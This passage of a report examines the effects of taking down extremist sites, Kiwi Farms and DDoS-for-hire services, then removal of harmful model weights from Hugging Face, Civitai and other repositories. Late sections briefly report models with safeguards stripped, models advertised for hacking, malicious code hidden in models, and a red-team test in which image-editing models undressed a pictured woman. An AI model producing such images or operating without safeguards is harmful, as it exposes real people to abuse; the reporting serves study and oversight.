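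A rule would still need enforcement. Cloudflare already bars sanctioned organisations, yet ADL found two Islamic State propaganda sites using its services. When ADL reported them, Cloudflare asked for more proof, even though both home pages prominently displayed the group's symbols and propaganda.

### The loss of intelligence

Investigators may want an extremist website to stay online so they can read its discussions, pose as members and trace its users. The Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Use of the Internet* (2011) describes how officials have to weigh the information they gain this way against the threat from the site.

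Its main example is a website that the CIA and the Saudi government reportedly set up as a trap. Analysts used it to follow jihadists' plans, which led to arrests before attacks happened. But fighters entering Iraq reportedly also used the site to share plans for attacking American troops. After a dispute between several agencies, a US military team shut it down, accidentally disrupting servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas.

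McNeal told the 2010 hearing that the team had used a denial-of-service attack, and that the American commander in Iraq had said the site was leading to deaths. *Options and Strategies for Countering Online Radicalization in the United States* (Neumann, 2013) seems to describe the same operation, though it gives the number of forums as three and the date as autumn 2008. It quotes a CIA official who said that the shutdown lost intelligence and damaged relations with allied services, and that the terrorists moved to other sites.

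Al-Hadj rejected the intelligence argument, testifying that the sites provided "no actionable intelligence" and that their defenders were contractors who made their living by keeping the sites going. The arrests in the Saudi case suggest that his first claim was too strong. Boucek thought some sites had considerable intelligence value, although he acknowledged that other experts thought that value was declining. McNeal expected that closing many sites would make the remaining ones easier to watch.

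Representative Sherman pointed out that anyone can read a public forum, but identifying its visitors usually requires the server's records. An American host might hand those over, but a host in a hostile country will not. The sites that campaigners can remove most easily may therefore also be the ones investigators could learn the most from.

A private campaigner cannot know whether the police are watching a site. The Combating Terrorism Center's *What to Do About Pixels of Hate* describes how 40 militant sites disappeared over a few weeks, which confused American counterterrorism officials. Joseph Shahda, an engineer working from his home near Boston, claimed credit. Telling the police before telling the host would give investigators time to object or obtain the records, but the site would stay up a little longer.

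### Mistakes and appeals

A host that relied on Anonymous's list could have removed many sites with no apparent link to jihadists. Enom had little reason to worry about mistaken identity in the case of Kata'ib Hizballah, but the worry would be reasonable for a group with a more common name. A registrar's mistake is especially harmful because it takes down the whole site, even if the complaint concerns one page.

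Hosts can be more careful about removals. Under its notice procedure, Cloudflare notifies customers before it removes material it hosts for them, and they can appeal. In the second half of 2025 it received 840 appeals over phishing, two over trademarks and none over threats or copyright. A low number of appeals could mean that Cloudflare made few mistakes, but some customers may have found it easier to move to another host than to argue.

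The owners of the two sites that Cloudflare dropped had much less protection. Cloudflare told 8chan that its service would end at midnight the same day. It also took steps to stop the Daily Stormer from ever signing up again, which left no obvious way to appeal.

ADL's reports led to the removal of The American Futurist, a site founded by former members of the neo-Nazi group Atomwaffen Division, but Cloudflare later reversed the removal. ADL treats the reversal as evidence of inconsistent enforcement, but does not explain why it happened. It could also have followed a successful appeal.

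Tech Against Terrorism attributes part of the problem to a lack of agreement over who should be responsible for removing terrorist-operated sites. It recommends that companies explicitly ban terrorism in their terms and publish reports on what they remove, and that outside groups check whether the removals harm human rights. Publishing the reasons for each removal would also help a site's owner challenge it.

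### Removal as a last resort

Neumann, a terrorism researcher at King's College London, interviewed nearly 40 officials and others involved in the issue and concluded that taking down websites should be "a very last resort". A British police unit created in 2010 had 156 sites shut down in its first year, but the government admitted that the procedure dealt with only "a fraction of the problem". The unit had no powers abroad, so owners could move their sites to foreign hosts. A Dutch system of voluntary notices, in operation since 2008, had the same limitation.

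He also thought that trying to suppress material could draw more attention to it. Fewer than 100 members of an extremist forum had seen the poems of Samina Malik, a young woman from London who wrote about wanting to be a suicide bomber. After British authorities prosecuted her, the poems spread to several thousand websites. A court later overturned her conviction.

Neumann preferred teaching young people to question propaganda, encouraging others to argue against it, and using extremists' communications to gather evidence. He thought officials could also train the company staff who review complaints and brief them monthly on new groups and types of propaganda. He expected this to work better than confronting the companies.

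McNeal had already called it a "myth" that takedowns do not work, arguing that the government had never made a concerted effort to try them. He wanted to make the operators of extremist sites spend time and money on moving, leaving less of both for recruitment. He did not expect to eliminate the sites.

Neumann's case is strongest against censorship and military attacks. A notice to a private company takes far fewer resources and leaves the decision to the company, and the briefings he proposed would make notices more effective. His argument also relied partly on extremists having moved from websites to large social platforms. They have since returned to websites, which Tech Against Terrorism (2022) connects with better moderation on those platforms, so hosts are more important now than when he wrote.

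### What a notice needs to succeed

The successful cases suggest that a campaigner first needs a target the host can identify. A listed group's official site, under the group's own name, should be the simplest case, but even then the host may doubt who runs it, as Enom did. According to McNeal, YouTube left up a channel that called itself the media arm of al-Qaeda in Yemen, saying it could not verify who ran it.

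The reviewer must also be able to judge the material by reading it. Namecheap could see within a day that Muslims.Network supported Islamic State, because the site described itself as an "advocate of the Mujahideen" and carried one of the group's recent videos. A forum with thousands of ordinary posts and a few members who praise attacks would take much longer to assess.

Finally, the host must have something to lose by refusing. GoDaddy dropped the Daily Stormer after a tweet about the site went viral, but refused the Counter Extremism Project's requests to drop another Kata'ib Hizballah site and the site of the Hammerskins, a violent neo-Nazi group. MEMRI tried to persuade Cloudflare privately, briefing it in 2020 and then sending it tips, but Cloudflare stopped replying after a few months and MEMRI saw no action. MEMRI has since suggested putting pressure on Cloudflare through the company's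 investors and its government work, which included a $7.2 million contract with the US cybersecurity agency.

Legal pressure on Cloudflare has had little visible effect. The company told the US Treasury in 2019 that it might have broken sanctions law, partly by serving people linked to designated terrorist groups. The Treasury closed its review in April 2026 without a penalty, according to the ADL.

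Bad publicity is even less of a threat to a company that makes a selling point of ignoring complaints. After Cloudflare dropped the Daily Stormer, the site moved to a firm that advertised that it did not respond to legal process, according to Prince. Campaigners may have more success putting pressure on such a firm's suppliers. Counter Extremism Project's *US Justice Department Seizes Kataib Hezbollah Propaganda Websites* gives the example of Voxility, an infrastructure company that cut off BitMitigate, which had been serving far-right sites.

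A repository such as Hugging Face also has a reputation to protect, and it can identify the account that uploaded a model. But its staff would have to run the model and test what it can do, because they cannot judge a weight file by reading it.

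## Checking whether a website takedown worked

A host that removes a website can confirm that the files are no longer on its servers. To find out whether the takedown achieved anything more, a campaigner has to keep watching afterwards and compare the results with figures from before. There are five things to check:

1. whether the old address is dead
2. how soon the material returns somewhere else
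3. how much of the audience returns with it
4. where the rest of the audience goes
5. whether the harm that prompted the takedown falls

Anyone can check whether a site is offline by trying its address in a browser. Its audience is harder to measure because the figures usually have to come from companies that estimate web traffic, and harm is the hardest because there may be no figures at all. The early campaigns mostly checked addresses. MEMRI counted companies that had removed sites, and Internet Haganah counted sites that had closed, but neither total shows how many sites came back or how many readers the sites lost.

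### Dead addresses

A dead address is weak evidence that the material is gone. In *Mapping the Jihadist Information Ecosystem*, Fisher, Prucha and Winterbotham collected 1,648 shortened links to jihadist material from Arabic-language Telegram channels. People had clicked these links about 1.8 million times. Of the clicks whose destination the researchers could identify, more than half went to websites run by jihadist or like-minded groups.

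In May 2019 the researchers tested the links again. They got no response from 658, most of them numerical addresses of the kind the self-run sites used. They then checked 380 of the others, which led to easily recognisable jihadist material on popular services such as archive.org and justpaste.it. Of these, 285 still worked, or about 75 percent.

Checking only the self-run sites would have overstated how well the takedowns were working. Even for those sites, a dead link does not prove that the host removed the site, because the old address also stops working when an operator moves to a new server.

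Jihadist groups often post the same item on many services at once. *Examining Online Migration to Terrorist and Violent Extremist-Owned Domains* (Bradley and Shadnia, 2022) points out that the item then stays available until the slowest service removes it. If three services take one hour, one day and ten days, the average removal time is less than four days, but the item is online for ten.

### The outages at Kiwi Farms

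Much better measurements exist for the 2022 campaign against the harassment forum Kiwi Farms. A forum member had falsely told police in London, Ontario, that a Canadian trans activist had committed murders and was planning more, which led to an armed police raid. Others then tracked, threatened and harassed her and her family. On 22 August she started the campaign on Twitter to make Cloudflare and other companies drop the forum.

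Vu and colleagues had been collecting the forum's public posts for years, so they had a full record from before the campaign. By the end of 2022, their collection held 10.1 million posts by about 59,000 users. They added 525,000 messages from the forum's two Telegram channels and 4.6 million posts from a rival forum, Lolcow Farm. They used estimates from the analytics company Similarweb for visits to six Kiwi Farms addresses. They checked Similarweb's reliability against 19 million traffic records of their own and found that it undercounted visits but showed the same rises and falls.

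The table shows what happened to the forum as companies withdrew and attackers tried to knock it offline.

| Date in 2022 | Event | Effect on the forum |
|---|---|---|
| 23 August | DDoS attack | Posts fell by about 35 percent but recovered the next day |
| 27–28 August | Network carriers discarded its traffic | Offline for two days |
| 3 September | Cloudflare withdrew its protection | Posts fell by about 20 percent; a .ru address still worked |
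| 5 September | DDoS-Guard withdrew its protection | The .ru address failed and activity fell sharply |
| 19–26 September | All addresses were down, including the one on the dark web | Offline for eight days |
| 23–29 October | Zayo and other carriers blocked routes | Offline for seven days |
| 22 December | Carriers discarded its traffic again | Activity fell by 70 percent, but only briefly |

On 6 September, hCaptcha, a service that distinguishes people from bots, also dropped the forum, and the Internet Archive removed its saved copies of the site.

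The two long outages total 15 days, or 12.5 percent of the 120 days from Cloudflare's withdrawal to the end of the year. The forum had been offline for longer in 2017, when its owner closed it for 19 days because people were harassing his family.

The date of a check could change the result. On 20 September the campaign against Kiwi Farms would have looked like a total success, and the activist who started it tweeted that the forum was "dead", but a week later it was back. By then the campaigners had mostly moved on. Their tweets had peaked at nearly 900 a day on 25 August and fallen almost to zero within weeks. The forum's operators, by contrast, posted 107 announcements on Telegram about outages, repairs and new addresses. The forum eventually moved to a hosting company that its owner had founded.

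### The audience Kiwi Farms lost

Just after Cloudflare withdrew, searches for the forum Kiwi Farms rose sevenfold and its number of visitors rose by about 85 percent, but only for a few days. This is an example of the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something draws attention to it.

Visitors then followed the forum from one address to another. The .ru address had about 60 percent of the traffic on 4 September. When it failed, visitors tried four others in turn. After the forum returned on 27 September, nearly all the traffic gradually went back to the original address, but at about half the earlier volume. Posts, threads and active users also fell by about half.

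This was much more than the forum's normal variation. For daily posts, Vu and colleagues report a Cliff's delta of −0.89. The statistic pairs every day after Cloudflare's withdrawal with every day in the two months before it:

Cliff's delta = share of pairs in which the later day had more posts − share in which it had fewer

−0.89 = 0.055 − 0.945

The later day therefore had fewer posts in about 94.5 percent of the pairs. Leaving out the 15 days offline would barely change this.

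Some of the discussion moved to Telegram. On a few days in October and November, the forum and its Telegram channels together had more messages than the forum alone did before the campaign. But users quickly returned to the forum whenever it was available, and Telegram activity gradually declined. The number of posts on Lolcow Farm did not change significantly. A few people may have moved there, but its users are anonymous, so the researchers could not trace them.

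The researchers also compared 5,159 core users, who had written about 80 percent of the posts, with 52,430 casual users. After the takedown, about 49 percent of the core users and 13 percent of the casual users posted again. The researchers concluded that about 87 percent of the casual users had left.

That figure almost certainly exaggerates the effect of the takedown. The two groups add up to 57,589 people, which is everyone who had posted since 2013, so somebody who posted once in 2014 and never returned would count as having left in 2022. The same problem affects the figure for the core. The halving of daily activity is a better measure because it compares the forum's activity with its level a few weeks earlier.

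The users who stayed were almost as active as before. Core users went from about 3.5 posts a day to 3, and casual users stayed at about 2, so total posts fell mainly because there were fewer users. The forum also gained 1,488 newcomers. For their first two weeks, an automated tool rated their posts 2 to 2.5 times as toxic as usual, but their scores later fell to the level of existing users.

It is less clear how long the loss lasted. Kiwi Farms recovered quickly from further interruptions in 2023, but from May to July it operated mainly on the dark web, which requires special software to visit. Its return to the ordinary web in late July was unstable. Even on the dark web, the forum depended on others for security certificates. Harica, one of only two organisations issuing them for dark-web addresses, announced in May 2023 that it would revoke the forum's certificates. It postponed the decision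 a day later, after receiving a polite message about how few alternatives the forum had.

### Police seizures of DDoS-for-hire sites

Nobody counted how much harassment Kiwi Farms users carried out before and after the takedown. Figures on harm do exist for a more ordinary kind of cybercrime, DDoS-for-hire sites, which let customers with little technical skill knock other people offline for a few dollars a month. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied two rounds of police seizures of these sites and counted both attacks and visitors.

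American, British and Dutch police worked with domain registrars and other companies to redirect the sites' names to a police page.

| | 14 December 2022 | 5 May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Domains seized | 49 | 13 |
| Services that used them | 48 | 11 |
| Services that returned | 25 (52 percent) | 11 (100 percent) |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Effect on attacks | A fall lasting about six weeks | No clear effect |

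Many operators only needed a new domain name to return. Of the 25 services that came back after the December seizures, 19 used nearly the same name as before, typically with a different ending. Nine of the 11 services seized in May had already come back once. It is unsurprising that they did so again, since the operators who were easiest to discourage had probably already quit.

They also became less dependent on American companies. In December, 43 of the 49 seized domains (88 percent) had American registrars, compared with 9 of 13 (69 percent) in May. The numbers are small, but this kind of displacement would make takedowns through American companies less effective.

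Many customers did not follow the services to their new addresses. Before the December seizures, the 49 domains had 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day. Two weeks afterwards, their replacements had about 5,000 a day. Vu and colleagues put the loss at 80 to 90 percent, although the rounded visit counts here give 75 to 80 percent.

Part of the loss came from the 23 services that never returned. An average for each domain gives a better idea of how the survivors did:

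Before: 20,000 to 25,000 visits ÷ 49 domains = about 410 to 510 a day

After: 5,000 visits ÷ 31 replacement domains = about 160 a day

By this measure, a typical replacement had 60 to 70 percent fewer visits than a typical seized domain, which is still a larger loss than the one at Kiwi Farms.

### The attacks came back

The researchers used four counts of DDoS attacks. Two came from networks of decoy machines that attackers try to misuse, one from the security company Netscout, and one from the running totals that many of the services publish of their own attacks. Attacks often decline around Christmas anyway, so the researchers used a statistical model to allow for the season and the longer-term trend. The last column gives the model's results as percentages.

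| Source | Weekly attacks before and after December 2022 | Simple fall | Fall allowing for season and trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys | 45,000 to 25,000 | 44 percent | 39 percent |
| AmpPot decoys | 80,000 to 40,000 | 50 percent | 43 percent |
| Netscout, for the type of attack these services commonly sell | 100,000 to 70,000 | 30 percent | 16 percent |
| The services' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | 18 percent | 13 percent |

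All four falls were statistically significant. Vu and colleagues summarise the effect as a cut of 20 to 40 percent, which they treat as an upper limit. Two of the sources also showed a significant fall at Christmas 2021, when there was no comparable takedown, so the model may not have removed the whole holiday effect.

The number of attacks recovered within about six weeks, even though the seized services had not regained their customers. The two largest services, which accounted for more than half of the self-reported attacks, survived both rounds of seizures, and new, smaller services appeared. Customers had little trouble finding alternatives, since about a quarter of the internet addresses that visited a seized site also visited at least one other.

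The seizures may have had a longer-lasting effect on the people running the services. Two operators openly gave up, and one wrote that the income was "risky and unsustainable". On a large hacking forum, users seemed more worried about arrest than five years earlier. But takedowns alone may not have caused the change, because police had also arrested several operators, bought search adverts warning that the attacks were illegal, and set up fake attack services to warn people who signed up.

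### Three sites that moved

There is much less evidence about what happened when extremist sites moved. McNeal told Congress that the shaming campaign that drove Palestinian Islamic Jihad's site to foreign hosts caused it only temporary trouble. He expected repeated moves to take up a group's time and damage its morale. The site survived, but he gave no figures for its visitors or its time offline, so the case doesn't show how much the move harmed it.

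The removal of Anwar al-Awlaki's website in November 2009, within hours of a report by MEMRI, looked much more complete. Maher noticed at the time, in *Yemeni authorities are hunting for Anwar al-Awlaki*, that the site had also disappeared from internet caches and indexes, which was unusual.

But al-Awlaki could reach people without his own site. After it closed, YouTube became the largest source of his videos online, according to MEMRI. A year later, a member of Congress complained in a letter to YouTube that it had hundreds of them, with more than 3.5 million views in total. Middle East Forum's *YouTube Removes Sermons by Radical Cleric*, which quotes the letter, reports that YouTube removed some of the videos after American and British officials complained. YouTube later took down his lectures and sermons more broadly, which The New York Times' *The Case for Removing Extremist Videos From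 the Internet* called "a major victory".

After al-Awlaki's website closed, a campaigner who checked only the old address would have missed the audience of millions for his videos. Showing that the closure gave him a bigger audience would require knowing how many people had visited the site and how many views the videos already had when it closed.

Cloudflare dropped the forum 8chan in August 2019. The forum returned late that year as 8kun, hosted by Vanwatech, a small specialist host, and DDoS-Guard later protected it from attacks. QAnon sites lost popularity while the forum was offline, but the movement kept growing. Of the QAnon sites that Hanley and colleagues identified, 40 were registered in 2019 and 51 in 2020, and interest peaked after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

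Vanwatech also took in Kiwi Farms in 2022, so a specialist host of this kind could itself become a chokepoint.

### Designated groups in smaller spaces

*Digital Aftershocks* (Olaizola Rosenblat and Barnes, 2025), a report from New York University's Stern business school, argues that terrorist designations, combined with enforcement by platforms, can force groups into smaller online spaces where they recruit fewer people and spread less propaganda. This is the strongest claim that pressure shrinks audiences. The report used 13 weeks of monitoring by Tech Against Terrorism. Islamic State supporters, for example, had a hub called TechHaven on Rocket.Chat, software that lets people run their own chat servers. American far-right and far-left groups faced less enforcement and operated fairly openly on Telegram and X.

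The report's link counts give some idea of the difference. For one week in May 2025, the analysts counted links on other platforms to posts from three sources in each category. On X, they found 55 links to the far-right posts, 27 to the far-left posts and 6 to the violent Islamist posts.

This fits the argument, but it does not measure an audience, because a link may reach ten people or a million. The Islamist posts also appeared on Telegram 46 times, so their supporters still had some access to large platforms. Since the monitoring began long after the designations, Olaizola Rosenblat and Barnes could not compare the groups' reach before and after.

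Bradley and Shadnia describe what happened after Telegram and Europol, the EU police agency, removed most of the violent Islamist networks on Telegram in November 2019. The networks scattered across several smaller messaging services, and al-Qaeda set up its own server, which had more than 100 channels. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State networks later returned to Telegram but kept using the alternatives.

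Followers seem to have found this confusing. In March 2022 Islamic State supporters launched a directory of more than 150 accounts, groups and channels for people who had lost track of them after recent deletions. A directory like this is evidence that the group lost some of its audience because of removals, but it also helps that audience return.

Self-run sites can attract few viewers. The Nordic Resistance Movement, a far-right group, had 2,220 videos on its own video site, with about 343,000 views in total:

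343,000 ÷ 2,220 = about 155 views per video

The group had been banned from several mainstream services. There are no earlier figures for comparison, but an average of 155 is very low for a group trying to reach the public.

An audience that shrinks after a takedown may also become more extreme. Vu and colleagues cite research on supporters of Donald Trump who moved to their own website after Reddit banned their forum, r/The_Donald. They posted less there, but their posts were more toxic. Vu and colleagues also cite research which found that about half of the QAnon users on Voat moved to another site, Poal, when Voat closed. A takedown can therefore halve a site's audience and leave the rest somewhere with less moderation.

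### Whether a return means failure

Return times support the view that takedowns fail because sites come back. More than half of the DDoS-for-hire services seized in December 2022 returned, half of those within 19 hours, and every one seized in May came back. Kiwi Farms recovered twice, and Palestinian Islamic Jihad's site was still online years later.

The other reading is that takedowns succeed by shrinking audiences and making sites harder to run. The traffic figures support this. Kiwi Farms had about half its earlier traffic and posts at the end of 2022, and the replacement DDoS-for-hire domains kept a much smaller share of their earlier traffic. The 23 services that never returned are also a lasting result.

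The second reading is more convincing for propaganda, which needs an audience. Recruiters most need casual visitors, because the core already agrees with them. It is less convincing for a forum whose members organise harassment. Losing thousands of occasional readers may make little difference if a few dozen committed people do most of the damage, and at Kiwi Farms the core users were more likely to stay.

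The evidence that takedowns make sites harder to run is mixed. The operators of Kiwi Farms had to spend time finding suppliers and building defences, as McNeal would have predicted. But once they had their own host and protection, campaigners had fewer companies to approach. The DDoS-for-hire operators also learned to return faster. Among the services that came back under newly registered names, the median time from buying the name to getting the site working fell from 8 hours after the December seizures to 2 hours after those in May.

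Repeating a takedown may therefore produce smaller gains each time, unless it also removes the person who keeps rebuilding the site. Vu and colleagues think arrests can make a takedown succeed when a site is blatantly illegal. They doubt this would work against Kiwi Farms, whose owner had publicly condemned the crimes its members committed. They also doubt that court orders could match the companies' voluntary campaign, because going back to court every time the site moved would take months instead of hours.

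### Effects on violence

None of these studies shows that taking down an extremist website reduced violence. Vu and colleagues had no reliable data on harassment outside the forum, such as police reports. Olaizola Rosenblat and Barnes explain that linking online material to a particular attack would usually require the attacker's browsing history, private messages and other evidence that outside researchers cannot get.

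Website traffic can be a misleading measure of whether a takedown reduced harm. In the DDoS-for-hire study, the seized services lost most of their visitors, but the number of attacks recovered within weeks because customers could use other services. Something similar could happen with extremist sites if people planning violence read the same material on another service or contact its author directly. In 2010, a year after al-Awlaki lost his website, prosecutors in Yemen charged him with using internet messages to urge a 19-year-old to kill foreigners, according to Middle East Forum.

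Violence is also too rare for a simple before-and-after comparison. Suppose a movement's followers carry out an average of four attacks a year. If attacks happen independently and a takedown doesn't change that average, there is still about a 24 percent chance of two or fewer attacks in the following year, a fall of at least 50 percent. Researchers would need many years of data, or many similar takedowns, to tell a real effect from luck.

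Threats and harassment are more common than attacks, so they may be easier to measure. Vu and colleagues suggest starting with forum posts that publish victims' private information. A researcher could count these before and after a takedown, on the original forum and wherever its users went. The hardest part would be checking whether the information was genuine and whether anyone had used it to harm the victim.

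## Removing model weights from public repositories

Removing a model from a repository begins much like a website takedown. Somebody reports the model, and staff check it against the hosting company's rules. Deleting the file takes seconds, but it is hard to decide whether to delete it and to act before too many people have copies.

### From a report to a decision

To report a model on Hugging Face, a user opens a menu on its page, picks a reason, such as an ethical or legal problem, and writes a description. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, this opens a public discussion. An author who has made an honest mistake can then fix it quickly. But a public report also alerts people who want the model, and they may download it before it is removed. A woman who finds a deepfake model of herself may not want to complain in public, and she can email the company's safety team instead.

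Hugging Face staff do not always remove a page at once. In *Report*, an employee, no-mad, told the owner of a Space (a small web application on the site for using a model) that the company had flagged it after a private report. The owner could still open and edit the page, and the employee offered to reinstate it once the owner had removed the offending images or added safeguards.

When users flag a model as high risk, Hugging Face considers four steps:

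- showing the model less often in trending lists and feeds
- asking the author to make it private
- gating it, so that people must accept conditions or get permission before they download it
- disabling access to it

The company can also suspend or close the author's account, according to a copy of its policy in ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms. An author who disputes a copyright notice can send a counter-notice, which gives the complainant 14 business days to take legal action. Authors can challenge other decisions by writing to the company or going to an outside dispute body.

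The simplest way to judge a model is to read its name and description. GitHub looks at the whole project, including its configuration, its marketing, the sites it links to and the kind of help its maintainers give users. An author can get around both methods by describing a harmful model in bland terms. Testing the model would be more reliable, but it takes computing power and someone who knows what to ask it. Testing whether a model can produce child sexual abuse images is usually illegal, because making the images is a crime whatever the purpose.

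### The rules of four repositories

| Repository | Main prohibitions that apply to models | Known removal figures |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Sexual content that involves minors or lacks the consent of the people shown; content designed to damage or break into computers; malicious code | No known public total |
| Civitai | Since May 2025, any model or image based on a real person; photorealistic images of minors | 5 to 10 models a month and 400 blocked uploads, all for child sexual abuse material |
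| GitHub | Projects that support using AI to make child sexual abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or intimate images of people without their consent | No known count for AI models |
| ModelScope | Material that Chinese law prohibits | No known public total |

Most of these rules depend on what a model is for. Hugging Face promises "immediate action" against content "designed to" gain unauthorised access to computers (quoted in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*). A general-purpose model that happens to be good at hacking would probably not break this rule.

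Hugging Face also requires users to take appropriate steps, before uploading a model, to reduce the risk that someone will use it to make child sexual exploitation material or "pro-terror material". It added this rule to its terms after Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, raised concerns. The company now has to enforce the rule whenever it learns of a breach, and can face penalties of up to A$49.5 million if it doesn't. A campaigner who reports a breach can therefore point to a legal duty as well as a company rule.

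ModelScope, which Alibaba owns, operates under China's Cybersecurity Law. The law requires online services to stop the spread of prohibited information when they find it, keep records and report it to the authorities. Prohibited information includes pornography and calls to overthrow the government, so ModelScope might have to remove a model that Hugging Face would allow. A foreign campaigner worried about biological weapons would have to persuade Alibaba that a model broke Chinese rules.

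Removal figures are scarce, and even Civitai's cover only one kind of material. In July 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee (2026), asked Hugging Face how many Spaces and other tools it had removed for making sexual images of people without their consent. She asked for an answer by 20 August, but none appears to be public.

### GPT-4chan and the LLaMA leak

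The first widely discussed removal came in June 2022. Yannic Kilcher, who makes YouTube videos about AI research, had created GPT-4chan by further training GPT-J, an open-weight text model, on about three and a half years of posts from a 4chan forum known for racism. He let it post thousands of messages on the forum without telling users that a program was writing them, and put the weights on Hugging Face.

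Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the experiment. The company first restricted how people could use the model and then disabled downloads. By then people had downloaded it more than 1,000 times, and copies remained available elsewhere.

A year later, Hugging Face published a new content policy built around consent. It still preferred to let users and authors settle their disputes, "intervening only when necessary" (*Announcing our new Community Policy*, 2023). Case-by-case decisions can look inconsistent. 404 Media, a technology news site, reported that the company had removed models that imitated Chinese leader Xi Jinping's singing voice, but not similar models of Joe Biden.

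Meta announced its LLaMA models on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers it approved. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on 4chan as a BitTorrent download. Meta then sent copyright notices to companies that hosted copies or helped people find them. In March, GitHub disabled one project that contained only a short program for downloading the weights.

The notices made LLaMA harder to find, but programmers were already adapting it. By mid-March, a free program could run the smallest version on an ordinary laptop. In July, Meta published the next generation, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

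A developer that withdraws a model it published openly may also fail to stop its spread. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image model, and other users reposted the weights. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that a few months later the model had more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face. Many of these were probably automatic downloads by software, but the model was clearly not hard to get.

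### A count of deepfake models

*Deepfakes on Demand* is a study from the Oxford Internet Institute of models that imitate real people. It has three parts.

In the first, the researchers collected information on every Civitai model with the tag "Celebrity", up to December 2024. There were 34,439, with a total of 14,908,183 downloads:

14,908,183 ÷ 34,439 = about 433 downloads per model

About 80 percent were LoRAs, small add-on files that adapt a larger image model. Some of the people they imitated were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

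The models came from 2,804 accounts. Half had uploaded only one model each, but one account had uploaded 975. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that banning the most active users could slow the supply.

In the second part, the researchers studied variants of two families of image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They left out models that few people used, then read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349 to decide which were meant to imitate a real person. For ethical reasons, they did not run any of the models.

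| | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion variants examined | 3,872 | 7,119 |
| Of these, deepfake models | 11 (0.3 percent) | 799 (11 percent) |
| Flux variants examined | 1,286 | 3,072 |
| Of these, deepfake models | 186 (14 percent) | 1,085 (35 percent) |

About 96 percent of the deepfake models imitated women. The count of these models probably misses some, because an author who wanted to avoid attention could leave out the name of the person imitated.

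The third part compared the two sites' rules and examined how easily someone could make such a model. Online guides suggested that 20 pictures of a person, a good home computer and as little as 15 minutes were enough. Hugging Face already prohibited content that showed people without their consent. Civitai's rules at the time mostly concerned the pictures on a model's page, so someone could post a model that made sexual images as long as the sample pictures were innocent.

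Hugging Face had far fewer deepfake models than Civitai. Its clearer rule may have discouraged people from uploading them, but the difference may instead be because Civitai specialises in image models and attracts different users. Hugging Face still had 197 models that appeared to break its rule.

### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai depends on card payments, partly because it sells a virtual currency that users spend on making images. In early 2025, under pressure from payment companies, it stopped people from earning money from models of real people and made the models harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Years of complaints had not led it to do so. Despite these changes, its card processor stopped handling its payments on 23 May, LA Weekly reported.

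A day before the cut-off, Civitai announced in *Policy Update* (2025) that it would remove every model and image based on a real person, including innocent ones. It said it had to do so to continue talks with new payment partners. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe.

This removed far more models than a campaigner could have by reporting them one at a time. The makers had little money at stake. Hawkins and colleagues found that deepfake models had earned only about $1,500 in tips. The pressure worked because the site needed a payment company, just as an extremist website needs a host.

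Users had already begun to copy the models, organising on the chat service Discord. By July, more than 5,000 of the banned models were on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about 15 percent of the number the Oxford researchers had counted on Civitai, although the two collections may not match exactly.

The copies were still up more than a week after that report. The news site Transformer then sent Hugging Face a list of addresses, and the company removed some but not all of the models. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found that a few accounts had uploaded much of the material and that Hugging Face had not banned them. The company had also left up a model for making videos of an actress that referred to a film she made at 15.

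Some Civitai users could turn to Tensor.Art, a similar site. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that payment companies also put pressure on Tensor.Art, and that in July it "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models. Fewer convenient hosts remained for the displaced models, but users could upload them to a general repository, where they could go largely unnoticed among millions of others.

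### Removals in 2026

Hugging Face's approach had changed little by 2026. In early October it removed a model whose name advertised it for offensive hacking, a variant of the Chinese developer Zhipu's open-weight model GLM-5.3. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) found that the site still hosted other variants without safeguards by that variant's author, including another version of GLM-5.3 that users could get by accepting some conditions. Other authors also advertised models for cyberattacks. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed only one model.

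In July, Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that their safeguards had been removed. Stokel-Walker quotes the developer of a tool for removing safeguards, who says that it merely makes a model answer every question. Security researchers have legitimate uses for such models. But if the site removes only those that openly advertise an illegal purpose, authors can keep their models online by renaming them.

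A clearer case came in November, when a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public models on Hugging Face and found hidden malicious code in five, some of it meant to take over Windows computers. Hugging Face disabled the five models, but people had already downloaded them 2,428 times, and one copy was still available through Ollama (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*). The researcher published the findings only five days after the most active account behind the models made its first upload.

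AI Forensics, a European research group, used a language model to read the code of popular Spaces that made images or video. Only 3 percent checked their output for harmful material, and none checked users' requests, according to *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026). The group also asked the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture, and seven did.

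To see what visitors wanted, the researchers set up image-editing Spaces that returned only an error message. In a week they received 1,081 different requests, 73 percent of them sexual. Most of the sexual requests were to undress or sexualise a person in a picture, and about 53 of the sexual requests (6.7 percent) involved a minor.

Hugging Face reportedly said it could not technically filter requests or results across the whole site, but it can switch off an individual Space. Visitors then lose the tool immediately because they never had the weights. If the model's page stays up, however, anyone can still download the weights and run them elsewhere.

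### The chance that a copy survives

GPT-4chan and LLaMA both survived removal because people had copies. A simple calculation shows how likely this is. If N people have downloaded a file, and each independently keeps it with probability p, the chance that no copy survives is:

(1 − p)^N

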